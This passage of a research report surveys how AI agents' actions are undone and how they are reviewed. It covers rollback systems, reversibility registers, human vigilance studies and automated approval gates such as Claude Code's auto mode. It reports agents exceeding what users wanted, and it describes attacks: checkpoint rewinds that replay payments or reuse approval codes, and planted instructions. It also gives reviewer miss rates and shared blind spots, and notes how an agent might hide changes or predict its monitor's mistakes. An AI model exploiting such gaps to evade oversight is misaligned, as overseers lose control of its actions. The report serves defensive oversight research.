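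Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning, not the cancellation of real bookings. In one puzzle, a family must serve Thanksgiving dinner by six although the father's flight is three hours late. An AI model replanning on its own sent the mother out while the turkey was in the oven, which broke a fire-safety rule in its instructions. SagaLLM stored such rules outside the model and returned to the last saved schedule before replanning. Rolling back a schedule is much easier than rolling back a trip, because no hotel or airline has to agree to it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose the compensating action and fill in its details, since the model can get either wrong.

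An earlier system offered a partial answer to this. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their software therefore runs the action and then lets the user keep or undo it. It can provide the undo in two ways:

- With reversal, a language model writes a command that should cancel the action. The software tries both commands on a small mock database in an isolated environment and shows the user the outcome.
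- With versioning, the software holds a database transaction open until the user confirms it, or saves earlier versions of files with Git, a program that programmers use to track changes.

Versioning guarantees that the old state can be restored, but other users may have to wait for an open transaction to finish. Reversal avoids the wait but works only if the model writes the correct undo command. The model also writes the mock database, so the test may miss anything the model overlooked about the real one. For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues limit the agent's permissions, such as by letting it read email but not send it.

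In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) extended the transaction to an agent's whole task. The agent makes its changes in a shadow copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks all the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them all. Checking them together can reveal harm that no single step shows. For example, an agent investigating a fault might take the routine steps of reading a log that contains a secret key, summarizing the log and preparing a message to colleagues with the key still in it.

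In tests on 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped all 45 before anything became final, while Chen and colleagues' own versions of existing defences stopped 14. Rollback typically took about four milliseconds, but it covers only the shadow copy. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only keep a record that helps people investigate or compensate.

### Restoring the agent but not the world

Many agent frameworks can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's working state that an operator can return to after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but doesn't reverse actions it has already taken in other systems. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays again.

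Banks and other services normally guard against this by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. An ordinary program sends an identical request when it retries, but a language model writes a new request and may give it a new number. The bank then treats it as a new payment. If Bob runs the service that confirms receipts, he can crash the agent on purpose and collect another $500 each time.

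Zheng and colleagues tested restoring checkpoints in a simulated bank. Duplicate payments occurred in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 trials without one. They also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks.

The same flaw can defeat an approval gate. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use code as proof. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it received the code and tells it to delete a different customer's data. When this attack was tested, the code worked again in both attempts on a server that checked only whether it was genuine. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected the reused code.

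Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, an AI model would compare each new request with the log. If the request matched an earlier one in meaning, the agent would get the recorded answer and the action would not be repeated. If it differed, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They had tested the attacks but had not yet tested this remedy. It would fail if the model misjudged whether two requests were the same.

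### Looking for an undo before acting

A gate can also block any action it finds no way to undo. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), people wrote down which tools reverse which others and scored each reversal from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, one that involves a fee or other loss scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. For example, a sequence with steps that score 1, 0.99 and 0.855 scores 0.855, but adding an irreversible step lowers that to 0. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

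Kang and colleagues tried this with six AI models on simulated customer-service jobs for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline jobs, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest got worse. On retail jobs, one strong model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because the gate kept blocking returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

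The improvement on the airline jobs probably didn't come from finding ways to undo actions. In a follow-up test, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact reversals. The airline tools had none, so the gate blocked almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak model may do better at these jobs when something stops it from changing bookings. The scores also don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, and POLAR never ran the reversals it found, so the test doesn't show whether they would have worked.

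### Rating tools by how far people can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi's register, published in November 2026, is simpler than POLAR. It gives each tool a class from R0 to R4 in advance, with rules that can change the class depending on how the agent uses the tool. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) had proposed a similar four-class scale based on sagas.

| Class in the register | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Nearest class in *Revisable by Design* |
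|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing | Act | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | None |
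| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without permission | Irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues studied what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They proved that if the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no method of planning can avoid the work of compensating for it. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions at all. The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, but the result matters in practice because a more capable model can't reduce either problem after the fact, while a tool with a better undo can.

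They also built a program that goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action instead of restarting from the beginning. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as a full restart and wasted roughly one-fifteenth as many steps.

The two scales classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call them compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put them in R4 because the recipient now has the information. Compensable makes sense for an invitation with the wrong time, but R4 fits a leaked customer list better and is the safer default for a gate that can't distinguish between the two kinds of email.

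Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for R1. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The merged records of J. Martin and his daughter can meet all three at first, but no longer meet the third once the invoice goes out.

The register covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. It puts 62.1% of the tools in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that can change anything are in R4. These are percentages of tools, so the share of irreversible actions in real use could be very different.

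The protocol lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the result with the register, and 118 differed. Ten tools that the register classes as R4 had the read-only hint. If a company required approval from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the register, and require it for 41 that don't. The hints can't express compensation, so no tool could be classed as R2 from its hints.

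But the register is not a reliable answer key either. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with help from AI, and only Sufi reviewed a sample. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and agreed with the draft on 75 of them (50.7%). Most of the other ratings were stricter than the draft's. Disagreement was greatest for R1, the highest class in which an agent may act without asking. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools there and moved the rest to stricter classes. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change. For example, if an edit to a shared document automatically notifies people outside the company, the notification doesn't affect the register's rating, but a cautious reviewer might count it.

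### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also checked which past actions their gate would have held for approval. They used 2,158 recorded runs of one AI model. Of these, 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained an attack, meaning that someone had hidden instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page.

The gate checks the agent's earlier actions as well as the current call. Once an agent has read any data, the gate classifies as R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. These calls include opening a web page, since an agent can put stolen information into the address it requests.

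The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible. The gate would have held all 29. A simple rule that holds every action that changes something and allows all reading would have held 18. The gate's extra 11 came from treating web visits as possible leaks, and when Waghmare and Sufi counted those visits as ordinary reading, the gate would have held only 18 too.

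In the harmless runs, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. The gate's better coverage therefore added only nine requests, but both rules would have given reviewers a lot of work. The gate would have paused about 22% of the agent's calls, and only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs would have finished without a pause. Saving copies of files so that changes counted as R1 removed just one request from these runs.

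The replay did not stop any real actions. It shows which calls a person would have had to look at, but not whether that person would have recognized the attack. It also can't show whether the agent would have tried something else after a refusal.

### When a perfect restoration destroys someone's work

Other people often keep working after an agent makes a mistake. Suppose the mail-order company's agent changes a correct address to a wrong one in a customer file, and a colleague adds a new customer an hour later. At noon, someone notices the wrong address and wants to undo the agent's change:

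| Version of the file | A. Jones | B. Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy from 9:00 | 12 High Street | No entry |
| After the agent's mistake at 10:00 | 21 High Street | No entry |
| After the colleague's addition at 11:00 | 21 High Street | 5 Mill Lane |
| After restoring the saved copy | 12 High Street | No entry |
| After a three-way merge | 12 High Street | 5 Mill Lane |

Restoring the saved copy makes the file identical to the 9:00 version. A test that compares the two would pass, even though the company has lost a customer's details. A three-way merge avoids this loss by comparing the version the agent left at 10:00 with both the saved copy and the current file. The undo and the colleague's edit affect different entries, Jones's and Patel's, so the program can keep both changes. If the colleague had instead added a flat number to Jones's wrong address, the two changes would overlap and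 a person would have to decide.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A more cautious program, which restores a file only if nobody has changed it since, kept the later work every time but left the agent's mistake in place. The three-way merge removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the file for a person to sort out.

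They found the same problem in other tools. Git saves a programmer's work as a series of commits, and the usual undo removes the latest one. If a colleague has added a commit since the agent's, the undo removes the colleague's commit from the project's history and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stays on the disk. The undo also failed when the agent had committed halfway through merging two versions of a project. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way, so that tool's R1 label is wrong in this situation.

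In a test on SQLite, a common database program, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Undoing the agent's work by deleting the table returned the database exactly to its earlier state, but also destroyed the colleague's row. In another test, a rollback command issued after the agent had changed a record did nothing, because the tool had already committed the change. Saving the old value beforehand and restoring it only if the record still held the agent's value did work. This method preserved later changes to other records. It also preserved later changes to the same record, but then the program could not complete the undo. Undo is harder when several agents work at once, since reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out.

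Whether an action is reversible can even depend on the web browser. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it:

| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Editor with formatting, unsaved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

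Safari was operated differently from the other two browsers, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference. But the agent's action was the same in every case, so a register can't give "close tab" a single class that is right everywhere.

The tests usually had only two to four examples of each situation, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to check particular claims about recovery, not to be representative. The results therefore can't show how often an undo fails in practice. In the file and database tests, the colleague always finished before the undo began, and nobody tampered with the saved copies. An agent working against its overseers might delete the copies or hide its change until they expired.

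### What no undo can reach

Researchers have worked far more on helping agents remember things than on reversing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and only 27 with any kind of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. Those 27 include works on correcting a fact in the agent's memory or backing out of a half-finished task. Even fewer dealt with reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

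Public documents on agents show a similar gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 of them, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent uses tools and 37 how it records its actions, but only two clearly described recovery. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge what an agent had done. Companies may have unpublished recovery procedures, but someone harmed by another person's agent can't easily use a procedure they don't know about.

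More research could improve rollback of files, bookings and some payments, but it would not help once an agent has disclosed information. If an agent sends a company's customer list to an outsider, the company can delete the message from a shared system and ask the recipient to destroy any copies, but it can't check that nobody kept one. A company can repair some leaks by making the leaked information useless. It can replace a leaked password within minutes, for example, but it can't replace a customer's medical history.

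The "undo send" button in email programs works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, and Cordon's outbox relies on the same principle. Both give people time to stop a message but can't do anything once someone has read it.

People also act on what they read. Suppose the agent mistakenly tells a supplier that the company no longer wants its winter order, and the supplier sells the stock to someone else that afternoon. By evening the company can restore the order in its own database and send an apology, but the goods belong to another buyer, who has no reason to give them back.

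## Experiments on human and automated reviewers

Undo can't retrieve a leaked customer list, so someone has to prevent the leak. An approval gate can do this only if the reviewer recognises the dangerous request among the harmless ones. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do similar tasks. More recently, researchers have tested people who check AI's work and the AI models that companies now use instead.

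### Rare events and automated advice

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators became less effective over a shift. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face. A pointer moved around it in small, equal steps for two hours, and people had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their performance declined after 30 minutes, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention made no difference.

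People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people searching images in a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is a problem for approval gates, because nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless.

Automated advice creates a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard evidence against it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated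 aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only their instruments. In *Automation*, which compared the same events with and without an aid, having the aid caused people to overlook problems, but it also modestly improved their performance on the events where it made no error.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

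### People checking the work of AI

People often do better overall with AI advice, even when some of it misleads them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI model's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

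When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who were already wavering may have read them more generously. Even so, a reviewer who asks an agent to justify its request can't count on the justification to make a bad request easier to spot.

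Automation bias does little total harm if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists harmfully adopted its error in 12 of those 120. This is reassuring for diagnosis, where a mistake affects one patient, but less so for an agent that could delete a company's records with one command.

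Checking an agent's work differs from checking a diagnosis because the agent's work is already finished and may look fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions.

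The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would have revealed little. Time was a better indicator, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

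In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents live as the agents operated a computer through its screen. One panel showed the agent's written plan and another showed its actions. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tested an approval gate in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask users before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer, a feature it calls auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind that decision.

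A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approval did no damage. Anthropic also ran the automated reviewer on the same commands.

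The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Program blocked | Program allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the program would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). The program alone detected 89.0%, so adding the person helps only slightly.

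The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the program's rate stayed level. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

These detection rates can go into the earlier condition for when review pays. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each one that goes through costs $100,000. The expected loss without review is then $100 per action. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing and of false alarms, the results are:

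| Who reviews | Dangerous commands caught | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $100.00 |
| Person | 13.6% | $86.42 |
| Program | 89.0% | $11.02 |
| Person and program | 89.6% | $10.45 |

Even the poor human review is better than none, since it prevents about $13.58 of loss per action. When the program is already in use, adding a person prevents another 57 cents, which pays for 34 seconds of attention at a wage of $60 an hour. A quick glance could therefore be worthwhile, but a careful reading would have to catch far more than the testers did to justify its cost.

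The average also doesn't show how often a dangerous command gets through. On these assumptions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would attempt one dangerous command a day. The testers would let through about six a week, and the program would let one through about every nine days. The software developer Simon Willison made the same point about the 11% that auto mode misses. If the damage is permanent, one failure every nine days is too many for the program to be the only safeguard.

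### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product that performed best and published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, although the gap is so wide that modest design flaws would not fully explain it.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. Developers might take more care with a command that could destroy their own work, and would know better than a stranger which database matters. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found little sign of such care. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without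 close review more often than others did. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. These habits were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

A bigger gap in the experiment is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for it, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had separately measured false alarms on an earlier version of the program, and they were rare. But the commands in the experiment were "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easy to catch for a program that looks for known kinds of danger. Many harmful actions, like the deletion of "contacts_old", are dangerous only because of something the command doesn't show.

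The comparison is also limited to single commands, so it cannot show who would notice that a series of reasonable steps adds up to something harmful, or that the agent has misunderstood the whole job. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

Its evidence from real use agrees with the experiment. Among sessions that safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

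### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the program before it became the default. Claude Code allows file reads and searches without review because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder because programmers can usually recover earlier versions. A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

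Each check has up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. It cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

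The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic hides the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It hides the results because they may contain instructions an outsider has planted. This means the reviewer sometimes can't tell what an action will affect. If the agent cancels "job 4417", the reviewer may have no way of knowing whose job that is.

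The reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule suits disclosure because nobody can undo it, but it works only if the reviewer recognises the action as prohibited.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user, it stops. This keeps an agent from trying variations until one gets through. But it passes the decision to a person, and the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the program blocked. A user who knows that the program has just blocked three actions would presumably be more suspicious than those testers, who had no warning.

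The miss rate varies a lot with the test:

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the 1,053 sessions | 11% |
| Real cases of Claude going too far (52) | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside (1,000) | 5.7% |
| Outside testing by Apollo Research, before improvements | 12% |
| The same testing, after improvements | 7% |

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, used deliberately difficult cases, so the 7% is not an estimate of what auto mode misses in ordinary use. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without the reviewer.

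The 17% may be the most informative figure for everyday work, although it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

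### When one model checks another

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first misses. If two reviewers each miss 11% of dangerous actions, about 1.2% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but the full 11% do when they miss the same ones. Two AI models might well miss some of the same actions, especially if the same company trained both on similar data.

The results from the 1,053 sessions suggest that even people and programs tend to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the program caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the program's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught 6. Some commands may look harmless to both. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two deceptive ones could account for the difference.

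Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a blind spot in automated reviewers that better models don't remove. They tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on maintenance jobs with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one job, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that only the user's own files may be deleted. Deleting a colleague's files counts as out of scope.

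| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the permitted actions than of the out-of-scope ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The percentages aren't a fair way to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions.

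Yang and colleagues then sent the same actions to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all the requests that needed a second look, and Claude Code blocks an action when the model refuses. Its false alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

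Like the weaker models, the stronger ones hadn't been told the rule. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the missing restriction appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, if a mail-order company asks its agent to delete unused tables but doesn't mention that "contacts_old" must stay, every reviewer lacks that information. Adding a second model or using a more capable one doesn't provide it.

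When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the three products approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions, and they also blocked fewer permitted ones. With that sentence added, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the wording from the answer key, so it covered exactly the right cases. A real user would have to think of the restriction beforehand.

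Some errors remained even then, including one related to reversibility. Codex rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. A reviewer that is more lenient towards reversible actions can therefore approve actions it has already rated as poorly authorised.

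This evidence all concerns agents that were trying to help. An agent working against its overseers might predict its reviewer's mistakes well if the reviewer is a similar model. Anthropic tuned its reviewer mainly to catch excessive initiative and honest mistakes, although whether it blocks an action doesn't depend on the agent's motive. Yang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the reviewer's decisions, so we can't tell from their results how much protection would remain against such attackers.

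### Remedies for approval fatigue

An obvious remedy is to ask people less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. One group had to decide on every action. For another group, an AI model allowed the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the participant. The last group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

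| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person, every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Program first, then person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person's own rules, then person | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People did not catch more excessive actions when they got fewer prompts. The program had filtered out only harmless actions, so 7 of the 10 prompts it passed on were for excessive ones, and people still approved nearly half of those. Many of them probably didn't see the actions as excessive. In every group, at least 84% of the people asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had requested the call.

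The rules didn't work well because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. This suggests that users may not write the complete scope statements that helped so much in Yang and colleagues' tests. Some people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, which makes comparisons with that group less certain.

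All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and excessive actions were common. A reviewer who has to spot one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones has none of these advantages. The people and the tasks also differed too much to tell which advantage mattered most.

Another remedy is to ask people about a whole plan before the agent starts. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, while they are still thinking about the task. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones. A plan also leaves out whatever the agent decides later. Showing people the steps afterwards doesn't fully solve this. In three user studies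 of such displays, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) found that people's idea of a correct result was subjective and changed as they went along.

Better approval prompts might help too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making it clearer what an action will do and whether it can be undone. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference, and a program that learns from a tired user's clicks would learn the wrong rule. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of code changes were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. The comparison may not have caused this, since careful developers may be more likely to inspect one.

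Reviewers also seem to become more alert after something goes wrong, but only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, so the evidence is tentative.

To deal with this, many countries require airport baggage scanners to insert a fake image of a gun or explosive into the scans of some passengers' bags. The screener learns immediately that it was a test, and supervisors use the results to decide who needs retraining. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases like these also make people better at finding real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. A T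 was present in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Scattering 50 planted cases among them, or putting a block of practice trials in the middle, improved detection in the ordinary trials without noticeably raising false alarms.

This is one of the few remedies that work. Becker and colleagues list several that had failed in earlier research, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Both have obvious equivalents in an approval prompt. Planted cases have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

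A company could plant fake requests in an agent's approval queue, much as Anthropic's experiment did, because approving one doesn't have to run anything. The company would also learn how much its reviewers catch. But it would have to guess what the real danger will look like. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the planted cases mainly helped them find the letter planted most often. Reviewers who practise on fake deletions may therefore get better at stopping deletions but remain just as likely to approve a leak.

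## Usage data: how much review agents receive in practice

In the experiments, every reviewer saw the dangerous request, though most approved it, but in everyday use an agent can act without anyone seeing a request. Companies that supply agents keep logs of what the agents did and when users stepped in, and several have published summaries since early 2026. The logs are good evidence of how often people had a chance to intervene, but much weaker evidence of whether they would have caught a dangerous action.

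### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Claude itself read each call in context and classified it:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
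- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement, including the 73% figure, as upper bounds, so the share of calls that a person approved may be lower. When its researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right about calls where it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that screens customers' messages for abuse handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. The estimates may also miss some human review, because a customer's staff might check an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. Some of the calls weren't real actions. For instance, Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

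People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If mistakes on complex tasks do more harm, those tasks should get more human involvement than simple ones.

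The three percentages don't show how many irreversible calls had no human in the loop, which is the number an operator would most want. If irreversible calls were as likely as others to have a human in the loop, about 0.2% of all calls, or roughly 2,200 in the sample, would be irreversible and have no human in the loop. The true number could be anywhere from zero to all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls.

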